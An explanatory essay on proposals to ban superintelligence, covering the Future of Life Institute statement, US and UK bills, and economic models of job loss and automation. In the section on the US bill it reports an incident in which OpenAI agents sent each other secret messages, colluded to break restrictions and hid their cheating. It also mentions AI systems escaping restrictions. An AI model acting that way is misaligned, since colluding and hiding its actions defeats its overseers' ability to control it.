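# Should superintelligence be banned to protect jobs, autonomy and human dignity?

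## The call for a ban and what it would have to show

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several large companies are trying to. In October 2025 a coalition of scientists, politicians, religious leaders and entertainers called for a prohibition on developing it, and in September 2026 members of the British Parliament and the United States Congress introduced bills to impose one.

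Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that people would lose control of it and that humanity might not survive. Others expect it to take away people's work, their say over their own lives or their dignity, which could happen even if it did exactly what its owners told it to do. Anyone convinced by the extinction argument has little need of these economic and human reasons, but for everyone else they have to justify a ban on their own. Whether they can is a separate question with its own evidence.

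### Superintelligence and the AI of late 2026

The definition comes from the introductory paragraph of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which began the present campaign. To meet it, a system would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best negotiator at negotiating, and the best people at nearly every other mental task. Chess programs have outplayed every grandmaster for years but come nowhere near meeting the definition, because they can do nothing else.

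*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the Statement, refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than "essentially all". The difference matters for jobs. People might still earn a living from the tasks that machines didn't do better, but it is much harder to see how they would if hardly any such tasks remained.

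AI in late 2026 falls short of the definition but has quickly come much closer to it. The best models work as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that develop them. People still set the direction and check much of the work, though how long that will last is disputed. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems build more capable successors. Some experts have doubted that AI will ever reach superintelligence.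 In the Statement's first days, Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported both their doubts and the claim by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that superintelligence was already "in sight". The doubters' position has become harder to defend since then.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released the one-sentence Statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The organisers deliberately left open who would judge whether these conditions had been met, because they wanted to establish the political will first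 and leave the legal drafting to legislators.

A prohibition that ends at a date or when stated conditions are met is usually called a moratorium, although this one has no date and its conditions might never be met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal in a comment that Hardin published with the release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Many countries similarly forbid the sale of a new drug until its maker has shown that it is safe, and that rule is not usually called a ban on medicine. But Russell's description fits only the demand for scientific consensus. The proposal also requires public support, which drug regulators do not.

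An introductory paragraph above the demand lists concerns ranging from human economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, to national security risks and possible extinction. The conditions for lifting the ban do not match these concerns very well. Every scientist could agree that a system was safe and controllable, and it could still put most people out of work. Economic and dignity concerns could then keep the ban in place only through the Statement's requirement of public buy-in, if enough people cared about them to withhold their consent.

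The signatories are unusually mixed. They include Hinton and Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. None of the chief executives of the leading American AI companies did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

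About 65,000 people signed the Statement in the first month. The Future of Life Institute has since published two different totals. Its list of open letters gives 134,015, a count from late March 2026 or later, while the Statement's website gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The second total may be lower because it is older.

Neither number measures how many people want a ban for economic or human reasons, because the signatories had different reasons for signing. Russell's comment was about extinction, and so was the explanation from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi. He argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that nobody should build it until that risk and the risk of losing control of the future are very low. Robinson wrote instead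 that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity", and Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, objected to AI "designed to replace people". Solving the control problem would remove Mowshowitz's stated reason for the ban but would not answer this objection from Aguirre.

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures for it. The Statement sets no duration, and it concerns a level of ability that no machine has reached, whereas the letter used an existing model as its threshold.

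### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) objects mainly to machines replacing people. A coalition wrote it in a series of workshops, ratified it in New Orleans and published it on 4 March 2026 (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). In the preamble, the signatories accuse AI companies of running a "race to replace", in which machines take over from people first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles, while power collects in institutions that answer to nobody. They connect this race with risks to prosperity, civil liberties, democratic government, childhood, family, faith and community. The word "extinction" does not appear in the document. The closest it comes is a remark about "an influential fringe" that would like to alter or replace humanity.

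The text has been endorsed by 908 prominent individuals and 313 organisations. Bengio, Bannon and Rice are among them again, now with Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American trade union federation, added a supplement about work and dignity. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a petition through which the public can also sign, and by September 2026 the declaration had more than a million signatures.

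The declaration contains 33 principles, but only a few bear on the harms in the preamble. On work, the signatories ask that people share broadly in the prosperity AI creates ("Shared Prosperity") and that decisions about AI's role in transforming work have democratic support ("Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions"). On agency, they demand that AI systems strengthen their users' abilities rather than let them wither ("Avoiding Enfeeblement"), and that AI development not severely narrow humanity's future options or irreversibly limit people's agency ("Avoid Societal Lock-In").

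These principles are surprisingly mild after that preamble. None of them forbids an employer to replace a worker with a machine. Sharing prosperity is a direct remedy, meaning that it targets the harm rather than the technology, and a government could attempt it in a world full of superintelligent machines. Only one principle, "No Superintelligence Race", calls for the prohibition, and it repeats the Statement's conditions of safety, control and public buy-in almost word for word. The preamble gives replacement as the reason for alarm, but no argument connects this to a prohibition whose test is safety and consent. The lock-in principle is the most promising basis for one. If a society could not undo its dependence on superintelligence, it could not repair the damage afterwards, and that is a good reason to stop beforehand.

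### What control would leave unsolved

An AI system is controllable if its operators can direct, correct and switch it off, and uncontrollable if it pursues ends they did not choose or resists when they try to stop it. The safety argument for a ban, which covers extinction and the loss of human control over AI, is about uncontrollable systems. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* addressed only safety. It called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war, and did not mention jobs or dignity. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it.

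Superintelligence could threaten jobs, autonomy and dignity even if the control problem were perfectly solved. If a company rented out a fully obedient system for less than the wage of an accountant, a translator or a radiologist, employers would take the offer, and workers would lose their wages even though the system was working as intended. A ministry might likewise let the system draft its laws because it drafts them better than any official, and a young person might see no point in learning anything that it already does perfectly. Better control might even make some of these harms worse, because an obedient superintelligence would give its owner a workforce that never strikes or resigns.

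The word "control" in the Statement's list of concerns can mean control over a machine or control over one's own life. A person can lose control over their life even if engineers still control the machine.

The different grounds for a ban have different implications. Someone who wants a ban only for safety should agree to lift it once control is assured, while someone worried about human obsolescence should not. A state can pay an income to people who have lost their jobs, but it cannot compensate anyone for extinction. Because extinction would be total and final, even a small probability of it may justify drastic action, whereas governments routinely accept a small probability of high unemployment. Supporters of a ban sometimes list all these harms together, and the others then seem more serious because extinction is among them. An argument based on jobs or dignity needs its own evidence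 to meet the burden of proof.

### Five premises

That burden has five parts. For any harm that people expect from superintelligence, the argument for a ban runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would bring the harm, or a serious risk of it.
2. The harm is grave.
3. A ban would prevent it.
4. No milder measure would do as well.
5. The ban would cost less than it saves.

Therefore, governments should ban superintelligence.

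Suppose a paint stripper gives off a vapour that damages the liver. Before banning it, a government would want evidence that decorators breathe in enough of the vapour to fall ill and that the illness is serious. It would also want evidence that a ban would reduce their exposure, which it would not if decorators ordered the same product from abroad or switched to something equally poisonous. If a cheap extractor fan removed the vapour, the sensible law would require fans. And if the stripper were the only thing that could clean a vital part of a dialysis machine, a ban might kill more patients than it saved decorators. Any one of the five premises can fail on its own, and that would be enough to defeat the case for a complete ban. A narrower rule might still be justified, such as one that stopped sales to decorators but exempted the makers of dialysis machines.

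The argument is harder to assess for superintelligence than for the paint stripper, because every claim about what superintelligence would do is a forecast, while doctors can count the stripper's patients. The stripper's vapour also harms the liver directly, whereas a machine that can do a job puts nobody out of work until an employer decides to use it. What happens to the worker next depends on tax law, unions and who owns the machine. A government could intervene at any of these points without restricting the technology itself, so the fourth premise needs more defence here than it does for a poison.

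The ban in the Statement would end once scientists and the public were satisfied, so it would only delay the benefits of superintelligence, whereas a permanent ban would give them up. But it may only delay the harm as well. If mass unemployment would follow whenever the ban ended, the ban would prevent it only if people never consented to lifting it, or if governments used the extra years to prepare.

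### Where the disputes lie

Few people deny that superintelligence would cause some harm through displacement, the loss of particular jobs to machines while other paid work remains. They argue about measures milder than a ban, such as retraining, income support and labour law. Economic obsolescence is more extreme, because human labour could no longer earn a living wage at any task once machines did all of it more cheaply. Hardly anyone doubts that this would be grave, so the dispute is over whether it would happen.

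Economic disempowerment is the loss of the bargaining power that people have because employers and states need their work and their taxes. The argument here is again about milder measures, especially whether they would last. An opponent of a ban can propose that citizens own a share of the machines. A supporter can answer that people who are no longer needed have no way to defend that share.

The usual dispute about dignity, the worth or standing of a person that others must respect, is whether superintelligence would do it grave harm at all. If all human beings have equal worth regardless of ability, a more intelligent machine cannot take that worth away, but it can take away a person's standing if that depends partly on being useful to others.

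Supporters of a ban tend to have difficulty showing that it would protect autonomy. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their own life by their own reasons, and self-government is a people's power to make and change the decisions that bind it. Chatbots, recommendation feeds and automated decisions already affect both, and a law against superintelligence would still allow all of them.

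Two disputes apply to all of these grounds. The first is whether a ban could work, since a ban in one country would not stop developers in another and so may not prevent superintelligence unless states act together. The second is whether something less than a ban would be enough. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories, including some senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, from a group of online video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. A slowdown would give workers and governments more time to adjust, which may be enough to address job displacement, but it would do much less for people who object to superintelligence itself.

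## What the proposed laws would forbid

A ban on superintelligence can protect people's work, autonomy or dignity only if it covers the machines that would harm them, and that depends on how the law defines superintelligence. A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out machines that would do the harm, and over-inclusive if it includes machines that would not. The organisers of the Statement could leave this problem to legislators, but the American and British bills needed a definition, and the ones they use are very different.

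### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI below that level and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the rules.

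An earlier draft bill from Sanders's Senate office (2026), for a moratorium on new AI data centres, quoted the Statement's conditions for lifting a ban. The ban on superintelligence, however, is permanent. Congress could repeal it, but no scientific finding would end it automatically. Anyone who objects to superintelligence because it would make people obsolete should prefer a permanent ban.

The definition has two parts, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with their announcement, sets the first threshold at AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they introduced three weeks later seems to set a higher one. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's threshold as beating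 human performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also use "exceeds" and don't mention matching.

That difference matters a great deal for jobs. An employer has reason to replace a lawyer with a machine that writes contracts equally well at a tenth of the price. A law that says "match or exceed" would ban such a machine once it could do enough kinds of work. If the law says only "exceed", the machine's maker can defend it by showing that it is no better than the people it replaces.

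Both wordings leave open which humans an AI system should be compared with. The best models of late 2026 probably already outperform an average adult at many office and academic tasks, so a court that chose the average adult might find them illegal or close to it. If the court chose the best specialist in each field, the bill would be much closer to the Statement's definition and would not cover today's models. The summary also covered any system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the threshold. If the bill keeps that clause, developers would have to consider both what a model could do on release and what other people could add to it.

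The second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary included overthrowing or undermining the American government. A system could meet this test even if it were not very good at ordinary work.

The pause would probably affect employment sooner than the ban. It relies on a compute threshold, the number of computing operations used in training above which a model faces special rules. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, which the largest models had passed by 2023. The pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company wanting to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, firms would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system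 to the public. Automation would slow during the pause, because employers could not replace their existing systems with more capable ones. But the pause would end once the safety rules were in place, regardless of what had happened to employment.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. If the ability to deceive people were enough to make a system illegal, the law would cover some existing AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors cite an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other secret messages and worked together to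 break the company's restrictions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues, based on the sponsors' own account, that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The objection is strong if the traits alone make a system illegal, and much weaker if they only prompt the department to investigate.

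People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves the firm. Sanders and Casar compare these punishments to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

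The bill has not become law. In September 2026, the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill as a private member's bill, meaning one from a member of Parliament who is not a minister. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that Parliament has little time for such bills and that they very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support this one, but the government does not think it is the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

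ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence, wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It published the *UK ASI Draft Bill* before Sobel introduced the bill, so the version in Parliament may differ in detail.

The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. An AI system counts only if its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police means it could do grave harm to British security. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a system that could defeat the army would count even if it were poor at most other tasks.

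Most of the draft is about precursors, which are resources, skills and research aims that bring superintelligence closer. The main resource is computing power. The home secretary could require its suppliers to keep a register of who uses it, how much they use and, if the supplier knows, for what purpose.

Four skills count as precursors:

- attacking computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
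- acquiring financial resources;
- developing weapons and other high-risk technology.

The skills count only if the AI can exercise them without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to follow government rules designed to prevent material improvements in these skills. For example, the rules would require them to filter relevant content out of the training data and to avoid rewarding the skills during training.

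ControlAI calls the research aims "accelerants", and the draft names one of them, automated AI research. Intentionally working on it would be a crime with the same penalties as building a superintelligence. The definition is fairly narrow. It covers research in which an AI system determines or materially influences the objectives, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore let AI write its code as long as people kept approving the direction of the work.

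The draft makes it an offence to develop a superintelligence intentionally, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. It is also an offence to help someone else do so, which includes any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Developers accused of intentionally building a superintelligence could not defend themselves by showing that they meant to produce "benefits of any kind" or that they had followed a voluntary safety code. A company that built one to cure cancer would still be guilty. A court could not find that a particular project was worth the risk, because the draft treats the fifth premise, that the ban would do more good than harm, as true in every case.

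An individual could receive up to life imprisonment, and a company could receive a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data and hardware, and would normally order their destruction. The prohibition would also bind the government, so a ministry could not build its own superintelligence.

All of this applies only to activities carried out at least substantially in the United Kingdom. A company could build a superintelligence abroad without breaking this law. If a British employer then used it over the internet to replace staff, a court would have to decide whether the employer was "deploying" or "operating" it in Britain, and the workers might lose their jobs either way. Both bills would have their governments seek international agreements to close this gap.

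### The sponsors' reasons

In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) presents both bills as a response to growing fears that AI will escape human control. The sponsors largely explain the bills the same way. Sanders and Casar announced theirs as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" and cited recent incidents in which AI systems broke out of their restrictions or hacked other companies. Sanders later told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. ControlAI is concerned about extinction, and the purpose clause of its draft refers only to preventing superintelligence, restricting its precursors and securing an international agreement.

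The American announcement does not mention jobs or dignity. Casar said that superintelligence could put Americans' freedom, security and lives at risk, and Sanders told reporters that AI could be a danger to democratic institutions and the financial system. Sanders also said that the American people and people throughout the world should determine humanity's future, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." This argument about self-government would apply even if a superintelligence's owners controlled it perfectly.

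Sanders has dealt with the economic side of AI in other bills. In June he introduced one that would create a sovereign wealth fund (a publicly owned investment fund), financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. That bill directly addresses who profits from the technology. He may well think that workers need both the fund and the ban, but he has not argued that the ban is needed because the fund would fail.

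None of this settles whether the bills would protect jobs or dignity. A ban passed for safety might also preserve millions of jobs, even if its sponsors never mentioned that effect.

### Three test cases

Three imaginary systems help show how far the definitions would do this. System A is fully controllable and does 95 per cent of remote jobs (those people can do entirely through a computer) more cheaply than people do. System B is a superintelligence that always obeys its owner. System C can only hack, but it can do so well enough to topple a state.

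| System | The Statement's definition | The American bill | The British draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheap remote worker | Outside | Inside if matching people is enough; uncertain if it must exceed them | Outside unless it could also overpower the state, though the precursor rules might restrict its development |
| B: obedient superintelligence | Inside, until scientists and the public agree to lift the ban | Inside, permanently | Almost certainly inside |
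| C: narrow hacking system | Outside | Probably inside if it could plan and carry out the overthrow of the American government | Inside if it could do this to the United Kingdom |

System B, the obedient superintelligence, is the easiest case. Its obedience makes no difference under the first part of the American definition, which concerns only how well a system performs. The British test is what a system can do, and an obedient superintelligence could attack the state if its owner told it to. If its maker built it to refuse such orders, it would not be fully obedient to its owner. All three texts would prevent this kind of machine, at least for a time, even if nobody feared losing control of it. That offers some comfort to supporters of a ban who worry about a world in which every human skill is redundant.

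System C threatens hardly anyone's job. A government has excellent reasons to forbid it, but they concern security, so someone who wanted a ban only to protect jobs would consider a law against it too broad.

System A is the biggest problem for the economic argument because it could put enormous numbers of people out of work without being a superintelligence under the Statement's definition. It competes on price, so it doesn't have to be better than the best accountant, or even an average one. It is also unable to do some remote jobs and nearly all physical ones.

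The American bill might cover System A, depending on the wording. "Match or exceed" would very probably include a machine that could do nearly every remote job. If a system has to beat human performance in most domains, coverage would depend on whether System A's work is better or only cheaper, and on which humans the court compares it with. Training System A would almost certainly have taken more than 10^25 operations, so its makers would need the department's approval. But the department's rules are reportedly meant to ensure safety, so a controllable system might well be approved.

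Under the British draft, System A would be legal as a finished product if it posed no threat to the security of the state. Developing it legally could be harder, because programming and hacking draw on much of the same knowledge, and the draft would require precautions against abilities likely to carry over into a precursor skill such as hacking. A developer that materially improved its model's hacking while teaching it to program would also be presumed to have created a substantial risk of superintelligence.

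The rule on acquiring financial resources comes closest to addressing the economic concern. It covers an AI system that can independently run a business that makes enough money to pay for staff and services. A developer might avoid the rule by selling a system that works under human managers. The managers would then keep their jobs, but the rule would not protect the bookkeepers and translators below them.

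A minister could not tighten the precursor rules just to help those workers. Before making the rules, the minister would have to lay a statement before Parliament giving evidence or reasoning that the precautions did not restrict activities more than the identified threats required. Those threats are ways an AI system could become better at the four precursor skills, and they do not include unemployment.

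Both countries could therefore enforce their bans perfectly and still lose a large share of their office jobs. This seriously weakens the third premise, that a ban would prevent the harm, when the harm is displacement. The premise is more plausible when the harm is economic obsolescence, because a world with System A but without System B would still have physical work and some remote jobs. But obsolescence does not require superintelligence either, since machines could be cheaper than people at every task without being better.

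Supporters of a ban could respond by lowering the threshold to human-level performance, as the American summary did. That would cover System A, but it could also outlaw systems far short of superintelligence, including some that people already use and that do little harm to employment. Broadening the definition to protect more jobs would also forbid more useful software, making it harder to show that the ban did more good than harm.

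Lawmakers could instead define the forbidden system by its economic effect, such as any AI able to do more than half of all paid jobs for less than the current wage. Whether a system met this definition would depend on wages and electricity prices as well as on its abilities. A system could become illegal because its owner cut the price, and the same system could be illegal in Switzerland but legal in a country where workers earned much less. A developer could hardly know during training whether it was breaking the law. A rule about when employers may replace their staff would be much easier to apply, but it would be labour law and would not require a ban on superintelligence.

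## Job loss and the economic obsolescence of human work

People who lost jobs to machines have usually found other work eventually. The economic argument for banning superintelligence is strongest if they no longer could, because machines would do every other job more cheaply too. That depends on both how capable the machines became and the price of computing, which gets much less attention.

### Four kinds of economic harm

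A translator whose agency replaces her with software has been displaced. If she looks for another job and finds none, she is unemployed, and if she finds only lower-paid work, her wage has fallen. Economic obsolescence would be far worse, because neither she nor nearly everyone else could earn a living from any kind of work.

Power looms, tractors and spreadsheets eliminated jobs, leaving some people unemployed and lowering the pay of others. But each machine did only a few things, so people could move to work that it couldn't do. A superintelligence would be better than people at essentially every cognitive task, including any that displaced workers might retrain for. If it could also direct capable robots, moving to physical work wouldn't help either. Superintelligence might therefore make human work economically obsolete, a harm that earlier machines did not cause.

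Something like this obsolescence has already happened to horses. After engines arrived, horses were as strong as ever and there was always something left for them to pull, but most farmers stopped keeping them once a tractor could do the work for less than the cost of hay and stabling. Unlike horses, people can vote and own machines, but being fit and willing to work would protect their wages no better than it protected the horses' place on farms.

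### Why automation has not used up all the work

Suppose translating a book used to take 400 hours, and software now drafts the translation, leaving a person 100 hours of checking. A translation agency then needs only a quarter as much human work per book. But the price of a translation also falls, and publishers who could never afford one begin to order them. If orders rise fivefold, the agency needs 500 hours of human work for every 400 it needed before. Readers who pay less for books can also spend more on other things, which somebody has to make. And new tasks appear, such as turning novels into interactive audio dramas, which people do because the software can't.

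Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. The standard objection to predictions of mass unemployment is that they rest on this assumption. The objection works well against predictions based only on counting the tasks that machines can do.

However, someone can predict obsolescence without assuming a fixed amount of work. They can accept that demand will keep growing and new tasks will keep appearing, but argue that employers will give those tasks to machines too. Once software also checks the translations and writes the audio dramas, orders could rise fiftyfold without creating any work for humans. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), which Bernie Sanders commissioned from the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, similarly argues that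 telling factory workers to learn to code doesn't help them if a machine takes the coding job too.

The optimistic story depends on people remaining better or cheaper at some of the new tasks. The staff cite research by economists at MIT and Boston University suggesting that this was already becoming less true before modern AI. In the United States, automation removed work faster than new jobs replaced it between 1987 and 2016. Total employment still grew over those years, so this imbalance can last for decades without a country running out of jobs.

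### What people could earn alongside better machines

Even if machines were better than people at everything, they could not do everything at once, because time a computer chip spends on one task is unavailable for others. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the idea that advanced AI would therefore trade with people, much as people might trade with ants if ants had anything useful to offer.

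The idea relies on comparative advantage. Suppose an economy makes two goods, A and B. In an hour, a chip can make 100 units of A or 10 of B, while a person can make 1 unit of A or 0.5 of B. The chip is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of A for each unit of B it makes, while a person gives up only 2. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in B, and the economy produces most if people make B and chips concentrate on A.

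This shows that people would still have useful work to do, but not that it would pay well. A person makes half a unit of B in an hour. A chip could make the same amount in three minutes, so no employer would pay more for the hour of human work than for three minutes of chip time.

| Price of a chip-hour | Cost of one A made by chip | Cost of one B made by chip | Most that a human hour can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
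| $2 | 2 cents | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| $400 | $4 | $40 | $20 |

Wages could also be lower than this. If people made all the B that anyone wanted, competition between them could push their pay down towards what they would earn making A, which is a fifth as much.

In both rows of the table, an hour's maximum wage buys five units of A or half a unit of B, even when that wage is ten cents. Before the chips arrived, an hour of work produced one unit of A or half a unit of B, so a worker who needed only A and B would be no poorer than before. But workers also need things that machines don't make cheaper, such as land. If a worker's rent is $15 a day, a ten-hour day at $20 an hour easily covers it, but a ten-hour day at 10 cents an hour earns her only one dollar. Her rent might even go up, because data centres need land too.

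The outcome therefore depends on how scarce computing stays compared with land, energy and anything else that people can't live without. Chips might remain expensive for a long time if they had much more valuable uses than doing human work. A company that could use an hour of chip time to look for a cancer drug would not use it to fold hotel sheets. But when chip time sells for far more than it costs to provide, companies have a reason to build more chips. The price then falls unless a law or a shortage of factories or electricity, for example, stops them.

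### A model of full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) worked out what this logic would mean for a whole economy. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, mainly assumes that machines eventually learn to do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing, and that the total supply of computing grows without limit. He calls the first condition artificial general intelligence (AGI). It demands less than superintelligence because machines only have to match people, however much computing that takes. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and owners of chips earn what they add to output.

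Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price will rise without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it.

In the long run, machines work on every bottleneck task, sometimes alongside people. The number of people is limited, so if they alone did some bottleneck task, the economy could never grow beyond what they could manage. It is therefore worth using chips on that task too, even though comparative advantage might seem to suggest that people and machines should each specialise. Some supplementary work may be left to people because they do it so cheaply that using chips for it isn't worthwhile.

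In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the total amount of computing, H is the amount of computing that it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. In many models of today's economy, computers and workers multiply each other's value, so that more computers make each worker more productive. In Restrepo's equation they only add up. Doubling the number of chips does nothing for a worker's wage, which settles at A times the computing needed to replace her in the task where she saves the most of it. In the example above, that amount is 0.05 chip-hours.

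As computing power grows and the supply of human labour stays roughly constant, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the computers in the world may one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then be a tiny fraction of the total. This limit may be far off, since he puts present capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But software might do a job with far less computing than a brain uses, so the brain is a rough guide at best.

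Workers can still earn a decent wage when their share of an enormous economy is tiny. Restrepo proves that, under his assumptions, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce exactly what they used to. In a competitive economy, this move can't raise total output, so the workers must already have been adding at least that much outside the zone, and earning it. This is also why the worker in the example could always buy as much A or B as she used to make.

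The proof applies to workers as a whole, not to each worker. A surgeon earns a high wage partly because her skill is scarce, and she loses that premium once machines can do all her tasks. The proof also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo accepts that it fails if the workers in the zone have to compete with the rest of the economy for land or energy, but he argues that AGI would help expand the supply of both and that wages and rents combined would still rise. A worker who owns no land gains nothing from higher rents, so whether she is better off depends on how ownership is distributed.

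Restrepo also describes two routes to full automation. If computing power is the limiting factor, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise along the way. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on finding the right algorithms, wages can drop suddenly with each discovery. Some evidence supports gradual change. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with few sudden jumps. Gradual improvement would give workers more warning, although an employer can still wait until a machine is good enough and then replace a whole department at once.

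### Work that people want done by people

Restrepo's results would change if there were work that no machine could do at any price. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, yet spectators still follow tournaments between people. They enjoy these games partly because people are playing, which no amount of computing can replace.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch would protect many jobs. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and combines the skills of the world's best therapists, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best available treatment because a machine provided it. Both examples are persuasive, but in each the customer mainly wants a result. A couple hiring a wedding singer, or a congregation that wants a priest, may care a great deal about who does the work.

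Demand for services from other people could support many workers. If machines made the economy 50 times richer and everyone spent 2 per cent of their income on these services, that spending would equal the entire income of today's economy. Wages in these jobs could then keep rising as the economy grew, and workers' share of income would not fall to zero.

It is much less clear that the money would be spread widely. A recording lets one singer entertain millions, and spectators want to watch the best chess players. Customers may also stop preferring people. The signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration fear that machines will take over roles such as caregiving, where that preference ought to be strongest, before most other jobs. If they are right, the preference will protect fewer jobs than it seems to.

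### The American labour market in 2026

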